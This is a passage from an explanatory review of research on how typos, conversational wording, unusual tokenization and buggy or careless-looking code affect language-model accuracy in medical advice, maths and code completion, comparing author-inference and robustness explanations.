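This would explain why Gourabathina and colleagues report no change in the models' overall accuracy. If a model's advice becomes less stable, it will wrongly tell more patients that they can stay at home, but it will also correctly say this to more of the patients it had needlessly sent for care. The extra mistakes are still dangerous, since staying at home with a serious illness usually does more harm than seeing a doctor needlessly.

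Gourabathina and colleagues describe their results as evidence of "overall brittleness" and don't claim that any particular alteration will reliably push advice in one direction.

The gender swap changed the advice slightly more often than typos did, even though it introduces no errors and should not make the writer look less careful. A model's advice can evidently change without the model misreading a misspelled word or inferring that the writer is careless. The cause may have been the model's biases about men and women, or the small change in wording may have been enough to alter an uncertain decision.

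### Differences between women and men

Under most of the alterations, the models changed their advice about seeing a clinician more often for women than for men. They also wrongly stopped recommending a visit more often for women. When the message contained extra spaces, errors were about 7 percentage points more common for women. Advice about home care was sometimes less stable for men, but the models wrongly told a larger share of women to manage at home.

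Some of this gap may arise because the women and men in the cases had different illnesses and asked different questions, even after Gourabathina and colleagues left out conditions tied to one sex. A more direct test would compare male and female versions of the same case, each with and without extra spaces.

They also removed gender cues from the cases, asked each model to guess the patient's gender, and compared the groups formed by these guesses. The gaps were similar, even though the guesses were little better than chance. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model's perception of the patient matters.

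The guesses may also have depended on the illness. In the cancer cases, GPT-4 never recommended urgent action for a patient it had guessed to be female. If it tended to guess "female" for less urgent cases, comparing patients by guessed gender would partly mean comparing urgent cases with non-urgent ones.

### Diagnosis in conversation

Gourabathina and colleagues also tested seven of the alterations on 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams, in which the model had to name the disease. They presented the cases as the original description, as conversations with a simulated patient, and as a summary of such a conversation. Every alteration lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points in every format, and typos lowered it by 6.5 to 7.5 points.

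This loss is hard to attribute to bad writing, because swapping the patient's gender also lowered accuracy, by 7.4 to 7.7 points. The exam cases come from a public collection, so the models may have seen some of them in training. If so, any change to the text could make the answer harder to recall, whether or not it made the writing worse.

In the conversations, a GPT-4 model played the patient and answered in its own words from the case description. If the typos were in that description, many of them probably never reached the model that made the diagnosis. Yet accuracy fell about as much as when that model read the altered description directly.

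### When is changed advice worse?

Judging whether changed advice is worse requires a reference answer, and the graduate-school study has none. A list with one fewer school may suit an applicant just as well, and nobody can say how encouraging the ideal answer would be.

Even in medicine, the reference answers can be uncertain. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared physicians' and models' answers with the reference answers on gender-swapped cases from the same two collections. On whether to manage at home, physicians matched the reference for 78% of the Reddit questions and 74% of the cancer cases. On whether to see a clinician, they matched it for 89% of the Reddit questions and 94% of the cancer cases. The alterations in Gourabathina and colleagues' study changed advice most on home care, the question on which physicians in *Sense and Sensitivity* matched the reference least often.

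A change in a model's advice is stronger evidence of error when the physicians' advice stays the same. *Sense and Sensitivity* describes several cases in which a rewrite changed models' recommendations, in both directions, but not the physicians' majority view. In one case, about stomach pain, an uncertain tone led models to recommend resources that the patient didn't need.

A model should sometimes take a patient's communication style into account. *BayesBench* (2026) simulated patients who exaggerate their symptoms, play them down or insist on a diagnosis they found online. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave the patient's true style a probability of about 80%. Including the inferred style in the prompt helped several medium and large models judge how urgent the problem was. Adapting to the patient can therefore make advice more accurate when their style is evidence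 about their symptoms. Spelling rarely is, so there is less reason for a model to change its medical advice because of typos.

A model can also change its advice when it seems to have understood the message. *Script Gap* (2025) compared messages in Indian languages written in their own scripts with the same messages in the Latin alphabet, which many people use for casual typing. In one example, a patient had a fever and stomach pain three days after colon surgery. The model's written reasoning showed the same understanding of both versions, but its triage decisions differed. The case was an emergency according to the reference answer, so at least one decision was wrong. A single example can't show how common this is, and the written reasoning may leave out some of what affected the model's decision.

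The reference answer to a harmful request is usually a refusal. In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) found that small changes such as typos could make open models' safety behaviour less stable, sometimes by turning an unsafe answer into a refusal.

### Missing words

Leaving words out seems to do more harm than misspelling them. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of typos, words replaced by similar-sounding ones, and missing words on a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older type of language model trained on medical text. The models had to identify the sentiment of tweets, sort medical abstracts by type of disease, or answer questions about a medical note. All of these tasks have reference answers, and none involved giving advice to patients.

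The researchers added typos to up to half of the words, deleted up to half, or replaced up to 30% with sound-alikes. They changed only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which carry most of a sentence's meaning. In a summary with 24 comparisons for each kind of change, scores fell by more than 5% in 16 comparisons for missing words, nine for typos and seven for sound-alikes. Only missing words cut any score in this summary by more than half, in four comparisons.

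In over half of the study's 270 comparisons, the score changed by less than 5%. An error can even help if it hides something misleading. For example, the reference answer classed an abstract about gallbladder cancer as a digestive disease. The model classed the original abstract as a tumour, which seems defensible, but it gave the expected answer when the researchers altered words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer".

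If the same pattern holds for advice, a patient who misspells warfarin as "warfrin" will get better advice than one who forgets to mention the drug. The studies of patients' messages and graduate-school requests tried to keep the facts the same in every version, so they can't show how much worse the advice gets when people who write carelessly also leave out facts.

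## Is the damage explained by words the model can no longer read?

Unreadable words explain only part of the damage. Typos do the most harm when they destroy letters a model needs to recover the word, which is consistent with a robustness failure. But models can usually still read a correctly spelled word that has been split into unfamiliar tokens. And rewriting a question in rambling, conversational English lowers scores more than typos do, even though the spelling stays correct.

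### How one letter breaks up a word

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains how most current tokenizers work. The program that builds the tokenizer starts with single bytes (single letters, in English). It finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. A wrong letter can block the merges that would have formed a familiar word.

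Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*. The tokenizer turns "young" into a single token, but splits the misspelling "youneg" into "you" and "neg". Both pieces are familiar, but neither has anything to do with age. The model has to work out from context, such as the word "swan" that follows, that together they mean "young".

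A typo like this misspells the word and replaces a familiar token with unfamiliar pieces. An experimenter can separate these two changes by splitting a correctly spelled word into unusual tokens.

### Seventeen ways to alter a question

Hu and colleagues published a set of 17 alterations called HIVE in August 2026. Six imitate typing errors. The other eleven imitate what a model receives when someone dictates a question, possibly through an app that tidies the wording first.

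One maths problem asks how many sheets of paper Miguel uses in a month. The conversational version begins "um, so, like, if Miguel, uh, uses two pads of paper". The compressed version turns this back into a short textbook problem that puts the question before the facts. Small language models wrote the five versions that needed real rewording, and simple rules produced the rest. Nobody spoke the questions aloud, so the results concern conversational wording, not speech recognition errors.

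Hu and colleagues tested five open chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on six benchmarks: GSM8K, two newer sets of school maths problems, the programming problems in HumanEval, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA. They used 200 questions from each (164 from HumanEval) and repeated everything with five random seeds, for about 550,000 answers in total. The typing errors never changed numbers.

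The table gives each loss both as a percentage of the clean score and in percentage points. The percentage-point figures are averages over the six benchmarks, and most are calculated from the scores Hu and colleagues report.

| Alteration | Relative loss | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| **Typing** | | |
| Letter replaced at random | 5.9% | 3.6 |
| Letter replaced by a neighbouring key | 5.0% | 3.1 |
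| Two adjacent letters swapped | 2.8% | 1.6 |
| Neighbouring key hit as well | 2.1% | 1.1 |
| Letter doubled | 1.4% | 0.8 |
| Space missing | 0.9% | 0.4 |
| **Dictation** | | |
| Conversational version, compressed | 24.1% | 15.3 |
| Conversational version, tightened by Llama | 8.1% | 5.1 |
| Conversational version, fillers removed | 7.6% | 4.8 |
| Conversational version | 7.4% | 4.6 |
| Conversational version, tightened by Qwen | 7.0% | 4.5 |
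| Fillers added to the written question | 4.4% | 2.6 |
| Version in the style of a prepared talk | 4.1% | 2.5 |
| Capitals and punctuation removed | 2.7% | 1.8 |
| Numbers written as words | 2.0% | 1.2 |
| Sound-alike words substituted | 0.4% | 0.3 |
| Some articles and prepositions removed | 0.2% | 0.2 |

Typing errors cost an average of 3.0% of the clean score, or about 1.8 points. Conversational rewriting cost 7.4%, or 4.6 points.

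Part of the loss from rewriting comes from questions whose meaning was changed. An LLM judge rated 89% of the conversational versions and 73% of the compressed ones as still asking the same thing. Among those, the relative loss was 7.0% for conversational wording and 14.9% for compression. The judge was the same small Qwen model that had done most of the rewriting, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes. Still, changed meaning seems to explain a good deal of the harm from compression but little of the harm from conversational wording.

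The type of task also mattered. On maths and programming, the dictated versions scored 6 to 7 points lower than the typed ones, but there was no clear difference on the two multiple-choice sets. Hu and colleagues suggest that the form of the question matters most when the model has to construct an answer rather than choose one.

They also checked whether unusual wording lowers scores only because it stops models from recalling problems they saw in training. The conversational and prepared-talk versions, including the tidied ones, lowered scores by an average of 9.0 points on GSM8K, 8.8 points on copies of its problems with new names and numbers, and 7.1 points on newly written problems of the same kind. Models can't have memorised the new problems in the same way, so lost recall explains at most a small part of the damage.

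### How many typos does it take?

Hu and colleagues tested two models on three benchmarks, varying the share of words with a typing error from 6% to 100%. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of the words had an error, then fell. When every word had an error, the worst losses on GSM8K were between 30 and 40 points.

The questions in the six benchmarks average 41 words, so 12% is about five typos. In the opening section's invented example of author inference, accuracy drops from 81% to 61% over the first four typos and then barely changes. HIVE's curve is nearly the reverse, with most of the loss coming later.

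This comparison depends on the example's assumptions, though. The example's model starts with a 70% probability that the writer is careful, and each typo triples the odds of "careless". If the starting probability were 95%, five typos would still lower accuracy from 88.5% to about 62%, so a higher starting probability isn't enough to produce the flat stretch. But suppose that, with that same 95% start, each typo raised the odds by only a fifth, which is reasonable because careful people make typos too. Five typos would then lower accuracy by only 2 points, and the steepest losses would come at around 16 typos. Author inference could therefore produce a flat start. It could explain losses of 30 to 40 points only if careless writers were also assumed to get far more school maths wrong than those in the example, who are right 60% of the time.

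The simplest version of robustness failure doesn't fit the curve either. In the opening section's example, five typos would lower accuracy from 81% to 48%. In a more realistic version, a model can restore a damaged word as long as the words around it are intact, so it copes with scattered errors but fails when there are too many.

Small losses may also go undetected in the flat stretch. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, chat models of similar size lost about 2 to 4 points at an error rate of 10%.

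The type of typo is better evidence of the cause than the shape of the curve. When Hu and colleagues changed 15.7% of the characters, accuracy fell by 23.8 points if they replaced letters, but by 2.4 points if they swapped or doubled them. "Paepr" looks about as careless as "pazer", so author inference doesn't explain the tenfold difference. Robustness failure explains it, because swapping and doubling leave all the original letters in the word.

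Errors also did more damage when they were concentrated in fewer words. Putting three errors in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as putting one error in each of 50%, although the total number of errors was similar (60 and 50 per hundred words). A reader can often guess a word with one error, but a word with three may be impossible to restore.

### What token survival explains

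Hu and colleagues propose that the loss of original tokens explains the damage from both typing and dictation. For each alteration, they measured what share of the clean question's tokens survived. Across 18 alterations (the 17 in the table and one that moved the question to the front), the correlation between this share and the change in accuracy was 0.79. The correlation for the share of new tokens was much weaker, at −0.28. Losing original tokens therefore seems to do more harm than adding new ones.

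The two extremes fit this explanation well. Compression left 52% of the tokens intact and lowered scores by 15.3 points, while sound-alike words left 99% intact and lowered scores by 0.3. A correlation of 0.79 means token survival accounts for about 62% of the variation in score loss between alterations.

But a low survival rate doesn't necessarily mean the model can't read the words. A compressed question uses ordinary, correctly spelled words, but it is missing original tokens because the rewriter dropped some words and replaced others. The correlation therefore combines bad spelling, different wording and missing information, any of which could lower accuracy.

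Broken tokens also don't easily explain the difference between swapping letters and replacing them. Either error should split the token for "paper" into pieces, so if the damage depended only on whether tokens stayed intact, both would cause similar losses at the same error rate. The actual losses differed by a factor of ten. For typos, keeping a word's letters seems to matter more than keeping its token intact.

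Fillers such as "um", "like" and "you know" are another exception. Adding them to written questions left about 95% of the tokens intact but still lowered the score by 2.6 points. Fillers may draw the model's attention (the weight it gives to each earlier token as it processes the text) away from the rest of the question. In one Llama model, their share of attention was six times as high for conversational questions as for clean ones, though still under 2%.

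But fillers can't be the main problem with conversational text, because deleting them did not help. Scores fell by 4.6 points when the conversational questions included fillers and by 4.8 points when they didn't.

Hu and colleagues looked for what else went wrong by reading a Llama model's answers to 20 maths problems that it had solved in the clean version but not in the conversational one. In one problem, a DVD breaks after 1,000 plays, and two DVDs have already been played 356 and 135 times. The model correctly calculated (1,000 − 356) + (1,000 − 135) = 1,509 remaining plays from the clean text, but with the conversational text it applied the limit to both DVDs together and got 1,000 − (356 + 135) = 509.

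In 11 of the 20 failures, the model misapplied or dropped a fact. In five, it did the intermediate steps correctly but lost track of the final question. In three, the rewriting had changed the meaning. In the remaining one, the reasoning broke down. None of the failures was an arithmetic error.

Hu and colleagues blame the damage on run-on sentences. The conversational questions averaged 18 commas and less than one full stop, while the clean ones had about two of each. Missing full stops alone can't explain the damage, since removing all capitals and punctuation from the clean questions did much less harm.

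In these cases the model could apparently read every word but misunderstood how the facts were related. That is still a failure to understand the text. It gives little support to author inference, because we might expect a model matching the level of a muddled speaker to make some arithmetic slips too. But 20 answers from one model are a small sample.

### Breaking up words without changing the text

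Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of unfamiliar tokens separately from that of bad spelling. Most words can be split into tokens in several ways. For example, "cat" is normally one token, but it can also be split into "c" and "at". They gave three chat models ordinary prompts in unusual tokens, either splitting the normal tokens at random or cutting the whole text into single letters. The text itself stayed the same, so it showed no sign of a careless writer.

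The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept, averaged over 20 benchmarks, and how many points it lost on GSM8K's maths problems.

| Model | Score kept, random splits | Score kept, single letters | GSM8K loss, random splits | GSM8K loss, single letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 93.4% | 90.8% | 6.1 points | 8.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 87.7% | 79.4% | 11.7 points | 16.0 points |
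| OLMo 2 (7B) | 73.1% | 62.0% | 23.1 points | 35.8 points |

Unfamiliar tokens alone are therefore enough to lower scores. The single-letter version broke up nearly every word, compared with about one in ten in a realistic typing test, yet Qwen lost under 10 points on GSM8K and Llama lost 16. HIVE's worst typing errors lowered scores by 30 to 40 points when they affected every word. The comparison is rough because the models and methods differ, but it suggests that wrong letters cause much of the harm in heavily misspelled text.

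Unusual tokens sometimes helped. When Llama received the text as single letters, its accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code. Models may handle unusual tokens less well outside English, since *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) finds that robustness to them varies between languages.

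Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tested more directly whether a model recognises re-split text. They gave OLMo 2 a passage split into unusual tokens, told it that an identical passage followed, and measured how well it predicted the normal version. The typical probability it gave each correct token was about 8% without the first passage and about 94% with it, so the model could evidently read the re-split text.

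Models learn this gradually. Jain and colleagues compared OLMo 2's internal state for clean programming prompts with its state for the same prompts split into different tokens or given typos. For both kinds of change, the average difference shrank during training in every layer they examined except the last, even though the training text used only the standard tokens.

They then used HumanEval to compare re-splitting with typos. They made many versions of each problem, with changes at several rates, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of a given number of versions led to a correct program. Typos led to more solved problems than re-splitting did, and repeated attempts at the clean prompt led to the most.

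Jain and colleagues infer that typos must do more than change token boundaries, because visible changes to the text lead to more varied attempts. A simpler explanation is that re-splitting broke up the text more thoroughly. A typo changed only one letter in a token, while a re-split could cut the token into many pieces, and the re-split prompts were longer. The result shows that a model can do worse on a task even when nothing visible in the prompt suggests a careless writer, but not how much of the harm from an ordinary typo comes from the broken token.

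A re-split prompt may still look carelessly written to the model, though. Zheng and colleagues asked a Llama base model and its chat version to repeat re-split words, correcting any typos. Both got more than 90% right. But when they had to pick the misspelled word from a pair, one actually misspelled and the other spelled correctly but split into unusual tokens, they scored 48% and 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models mistake unusual tokens for misspellings, but a model that was bad at spotting misspellings would also score about 50%.

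Base models gave much worse answers than chat models to text split into single letters. One began its reply to a request for a recipe with "I aam glade tio hear". The Llama base model could repeat re-split words almost as well as the chat model, so an inability to read the words can't explain the gap. According to Zheng and colleagues, base models treat the split text as misspelled and imitate the misspellings. Most of the problem disappeared after the first stage of chat training, in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good responses.

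### Parts of the network that respond to typos

If models repair misspelled words, some parts of the network should be more active when a prompt contains a misspelling. Tsuji and colleagues looked for such parts in ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They gave each model dictionary definitions, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word being defined, in this case "cygnet". They kept only the definitions for which the model gave the right word, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important words.

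With one typo, accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, 93% for the 9-billion model and 95% for the 27-billion model. The larger models could evidently repair more of the damage, at least in this simple task.

To separate the response to a misspelling from the response to extra tokens, the researchers also split correctly spelled words into the same number of pieces. For "you" + "neg", the comparison was "y" + "oung". They scored each neuron (a single unit in the network) by

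Δ = activation with typo − max(activation with clean word, activation with split word)

A high score means the neuron responds more strongly to a misspelled word than to either correctly spelled version. The paper calls the top 0.5% "typo neurons". Some were in the early layers, which are thought to combine the pieces of a word, or in the late layers, which are thought to turn words back into tokens. All the models also had many in the middle layers, which draw on more of the surrounding text.

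Switching off the typo neurons lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions, but it lowered accuracy on *clean* definitions by at least as much.

| Gemma 2 model | Clean text, normal | Clean text, typo neurons off | One typo, normal | One typo, typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 100% | 84% | 86% | 73% |
| 9B | 100% | 93% | 93% | 90% |
| 27B | 100% | 96% | 95% | 91% |

Switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect on either kind of text. The typo neurons therefore matter, but they aren't a separate spelling corrector. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that these neurons help with grammar and word structure in general.

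The researchers also looked for "typo heads", the attention heads whose behaviour changed most with typos. An attention head is a component that lets the model use information from earlier tokens when it processes the current one. The typo heads spread their attention over more of the text, as one would expect if the model were using context to work out the word. But in the two larger Gemma models, switching off random heads did more harm than switching off typo heads, so typo heads don't seem especially important for repairing typos.

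Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo has disrupted. A neuron could also respond because a misspelling carries information about the writer, which they didn't test. The results fit the view that models use context to restore misspelled words, but they don't rule out that models infer something about the writer from the misspellings.

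### Does thinking first help?

Hu and colleagues tested one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, on 164 maths problems with its "thinking" mode on and off. Thinking raised its score on the unaltered problems from 78.7% to 88.4%. The table shows how far each alteration lowered the score in each mode.

| Alteration | Loss without thinking | Loss with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Letter replaced at random | 7.3 points | none measurable |
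| Letter replaced by a neighbouring key | 6.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Fillers added | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |
| Conversational version | 6.4 points | 5.5 points |
| Prepared-talk version | 4.3 points | 4.3 points |
| Compressed version | 27.0 points | 33.5 points |

Thinking removed most of the harm from typing errors but little of the harm from conversational wording. With only 164 problems, a single answer changes a score by 0.6 points, so the small differences may be due to chance.

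Hu and colleagues say that thinking repairs alterations that leave the original tokens in place. They also say that replacing a letter does more harm than doubling one because replacement destroys the original letter. These explanations conflict, because thinking removed the whole measurable effect of random replacement, the most damaging typing error in the main test.

A better explanation may be that thinking helps when the prompt still contains enough information to recover what the writer meant. "Pazer" in a question about sheets can only be "paper", and a model that restates the problem while reasoning will write the word correctly and can then work from the corrected version. Zheng and colleagues suggest something similar about re-split prompts, because models' scores fell less when they wrote out an answer than when they only chose an option. Restating a problem won't help if the model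 has misunderstood how the facts fit together, or if compression has removed one of them.

Not every reasoning model is protected in this way. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, typos hurt GPT-5.4's performance more with reasoning on than off. But those typos could change numbers, whereas HIVE's typing errors did not.

### Correcting the text or retraining the model

A model can also correct the spelling in a separate step before it answers. Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, gave a language model pairs of damaged and clean questions and had it write an instruction for correcting similar errors. After correcting a question, the system added a second automatically written instruction on how to solve it. With GPT-3.5 Turbo on six sets of maths problems, wrong and scrambled letters lowered average accuracy from 84.3% to 77.5%, and the two steps together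 raised it to 82.2%.

Correction probably explains only part of that recovery. On MultiArith's arithmetic problems, the full method scored 95.0% on misspelled questions, while GPT-3.5 Turbo without the method scored 90.5% on clean ones. The second instruction must therefore have improved the model's problem-solving as well. Showing the model examples of step-by-step reasoning, with no correction, raised average accuracy on the misspelled questions to 80.2%. As the opening section explained, a recovery after correction is also consistent with every explanation of why typos lower accuracy.

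Tidying up conversational text was less successful than correcting spelling. In HIVE, one version tightened by a language model did slightly less damage than the untouched conversational text, the other did slightly more, and compressing the text did much more. Rewriting whole sentences gives a program more chances to alter the question than correcting spelling, where there is usually one obvious word to restore.

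Another option is to train models on damaged text. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites 2018 work by Heigold and colleagues, who found that noisy text badly harmed common neural networks of the time but training on it reduced the harm. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2019 paper by Karpukhin and colleagues, who found that training translation systems on artificial errors made them more robust to natural ones. We would expect these results if typos do harm because they are unfamiliar. But such training could also teach a model that misspelled questions deserve good answers, so its success wouldn't rule out author inference.

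Hu and colleagues had less success with a light form of retraining, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. They collected a Llama model's correct answers to clean questions, then trained it to give the same answers to altered versions of those questions. The table shows the retrained model's accuracy on versions it hadn't seen in training.

| Training | Clean | Conversational | Prepared talk |
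|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 57.2% | 60.2% |
| Stronger | 58.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Weaker | 60.3% | 56.5% | 58.5% |

The stronger training closed the gap between clean and conversational questions, but mostly by lowering the score on clean ones. The weaker training largely preserved the clean score but didn't help with conversational questions. These results cover only the two spoken styles, so they don't contradict the earlier successes with misspelled text. Conversational questions may also be harder to train for, because the model has to learn to follow a tangled sentence rather than recognise a misspelled word.

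## Do models continue poor text with more poor text?

Models can write buggier code after reading buggy code. There is much less evidence that they do so after code that looks careless but works.

Code completion offers the closest test of whether a model matches the quality of the text it continues. The model picks up a file that a programmer has partly written, whereas in a chat it writes a separate reply to the user's question. If the model infers the programmer's ability and matches it, its code should be about as good or bad as theirs. The result is also easy to score with unit tests, which run the finished program on sample inputs and check the outputs.

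### Buggy examples before a new task

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of this on Codex, a family of OpenAI models trained to predict text and then public code from GitHub. These are base models, in which author inference should be strongest.

The researchers used 158 problems from HumanEval, each of which describes a function in English. For 30 of these, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug. Before each new problem, they showed the model three other problems with solutions, either all correct or all buggy. One of the buggy functions is supposed to list the planets between two given planets. It works for Jupiter and Neptune but returns nothing for Earth and Mercury, because it assumes the first planet is nearer the Sun.

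Codex wrote wrong code more often after buggy examples than after correct ones, even though the examples were separate from the new problem and their bugs didn't prevent a correct solution. The paper shows this gap only in graphs, where it grows with model size. Adding a comment with the instruction to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs" helped only a little.

Chen and colleagues considered whether the buggy examples had simply confused the model. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub is full of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bug, such as a loop that runs one time too many. This is a good argument, and a subtly buggy function also shares most of its tokens with the correct one, so it should be no harder to read.

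The result is therefore some of the best evidence for author inference, but it has other possible explanations. The model may learn from three examples of code that doesn't quite match its description that the code needn't match, whatever it infers about the programmer. Correct examples may also account for part of the gap by improving the code, since Codex performed below its ability without examples.

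The growing gap also fits author inference, because a larger model should be better at detecting subtle bugs. But larger models also start out solving more problems, so their scores have further to fall. The weak effect of the comment is less informative, since Codex had no special training in following instructions. Nobody seems to have published the same test on the leading chat models of 2026.

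Codex also continued one kind of typo. Attackers sometimes publish malicious software packages under misspelled versions of popular names. When a prompt contained the beginning of one such misspelled name, Codex completed it instead of correcting it. This may have been copying, since the first few letters of a name largely determine the rest.

### A bug in the unfinished function

A bug in the function a model has to finish greatly harms its answer, but it is a poorer test of whether the model matches the quality of its prompt. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, took correct HumanEval solutions and swapped one operator for its opposite, such as a plus for a minus. They kept only swaps that made the original program fail its tests, then cut the program off after the swap. This gave them 1,896 unfinished programs,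 which they had a model complete.

The table shows how often the finished program passed all its tests. In the last column, the model had only the problem description and the function's first line.

| Model | Correct code so far | Code with one bug | No code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen (350 million parameters) | 43.0% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| CodeGen (2 billion) | 54.9% | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| InCoder (1 billion) | 41.1% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
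| InCoder (6 billion) | 50.6% | 1.0% | 6.9% |

One wrong operator in the code it was given lowered the larger CodeGen model's score by about 94%, to below its score with no code at all. The model might have written the rest as a careless programmer would, or the bug might have made a correct program harder to reach, whatever the quality of the new code. The model could add lines but not change the existing ones, and the tests ran on the whole program. In one problem, a function has to report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero, and the bug subtracts each transaction instead of adding it. An excellent programmer who continued as if that line were right would also fail the tests.

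Most of the evidence favours the second explanation. Dinh and colleagues read samples from the larger CodeGen model and found that in 90% of cases it hadn't reacted to the bug in the earlier line, and its common continuations were the same as after correct code. If the model had inferred a careless author, it should have written worse code.

The researchers also ran the finished programs through a separate tool designed to fix errors such as wrong operators. After this, the larger CodeGen model's programs passed 23.6% of the time if they had started from buggy code and 27.7% if they had started from correct code. For the smaller CodeGen model, the figures were 22.5% and 22.2%. The tool also broke many programs that had been correct. Once it had a chance to undo the swapped operator, the code written after a bug was nearly as good as the code written after a correct start. The tool may also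 have fixed some of the models' own mistakes, but these results, like the earlier ones, show little sign that the models wrote worse code after a bug.

Real bugs were harder to repair. In a second set, built from people's rejected and accepted answers to programming contests, the larger CodeGen model's score fell from 37.8% to 4.3%, and the repair tool raised it only to 4.7%. The tool may have missed the bugs, or the model's own code may have been worse.

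Models can sometimes work around a bug. In one case, the experimenters had changed "not equal" to "equal", and the model reversed the logic of the code that followed, producing a different but correct program. This takes more skill than an ordinary continuation, which is another reason a low score doesn't show that the model was imitating a bad programmer.

### Places where programmers made mistakes

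Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, tested seven models on 546 real bugs from open-source Java projects. They gave each model all the code before the faulty line, had it write the next line, and compared that line with the original bug and the later correction.

On average, 151 of a model's lines were closer to the correction, 149 were closer to the bug, and about 246 resembled neither. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did about as badly, with 192 lines closer to the correction and 178 closer to the bug.

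The result shows that models often go wrong where people did, perhaps because those lines are difficult. GPT-4 exactly reproduced the correct line in only 12% of these places, compared with 30% for ordinary lines of the same kind. This doesn't establish that models match the quality of the code they are given. The prompt stopped just before the bug, so the model had no faulty line to imitate, and the study didn't compare careful and careless versions of the preceding code.

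Guo and colleagues suggest that models have memorised the historical bugs, which remain in public records of old code. GPT-4o reproduced the original bug exactly in 83% of its buggy lines. That share was about 21%, calculated from the published counts, on a newer collection of bugs that models were less likely to have seen in training. But GPT-4o's correct and buggy lines were still almost equally common there (28.5% and 29.9% of the total). Memorisation may explain why a model repeats a bug word for word, but it doesn't seem to explain why the model gets the line wrong so often.

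The ratio also depends on a rough measure, because the researchers scored how similar the lines looked and didn't run the code. A bug and its correction may differ by only one character, so a line that matches neither exactly can be counted as either one almost by chance.

### Careless-looking code that works

Unlike most typos, a bug changes what a program does. Misspelling a comment or using the same lazy name for a variable throughout leaves the program's behavior unchanged. Changes like these can show whether a model reacts to signs of poor work when the logic is sound.

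In *ReCode*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) collected more than 30 such changes. They added typos to descriptions ("Wrihe a function") and function names ("finf_char_long"), replaced variable names with "VAR_0" or random characters, and inserted blank lines. Other changes were neutral, such as writing "b > a" instead of "a < b". Human reviewers judged that over 90% of the altered prompts kept their meaning.

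The models of the time were most sensitive to changes in code structure. These changes included both neutral rewrites and careless-looking ones, such as useless code and meaningless variable names, so the result doesn't show which kind caused the harm. One published failure came from a purely stylistic switch between two naming styles that are both common among competent programmers. When the function name "remove_lowercase" became "removeLowercase", CodeGen stopped removing the lower-case letters and converted the whole text to lower case instead.

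*ReCode*'s scoring also makes models look fragile. Wang and colleagues made several random versions of each prompt and counted a problem as solved only if the model solved every version. If a model had an independent 5% chance of failing each of five versions, it would fail 23% of the problems.

In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested uninformative names separately from misleading ones. They gave four chat models the beginning of a HumanEval function without the English description, and scored the completed functions with unit tests. They replaced the names in the code with natural words of similar meaning, with placeholders such as "var0", or with names from an unrelated program.

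| Model | Original names | Similar names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.9% | 61.4% | 65.4% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 62.2% | 52.3% | 58.3% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2% | 83.1% | 89.4% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 73.2% |

Placeholders lowered scores by less than 2 points on average, although DeepSeek's score rose. Similar names lowered scores by about 8 points, even though they look more professional than "var0". Author inference predicts the reverse. The result is also surprising because placeholders remove clues about what the function should do, which might have lowered scores by itself. However, names as regular as "var0" and "var1" may suggest that the code came from a program that rewrites code rather than from a careless person.

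Misleading names did much more harm, lowering scores by an average of 19 points, and the models' mistakes often matched the meaning of the names. In another test, the models chose between a correct description of some code and a description of the program that the misleading names came from. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 93% to 52%, about the same as guessing. The other three models fell from about 99% to between 73% and 79% with the misleading names, but hardly changed with placeholders. The models relied on false information in the names, which can explain their errors without any judgement about the programmer.

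Variable names matter less when the model can get the same information elsewhere. Shen and colleagues also had models identify a variable's type, such as a number or a list, when the surrounding code already determined the type. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by at most 3 points in either direction, and none of the changes were statistically significant.

Useless code, another sign of poor work, lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 14 points when the model had to judge whether a description matched some code, but it lowered the other three models' accuracy by less than a point.

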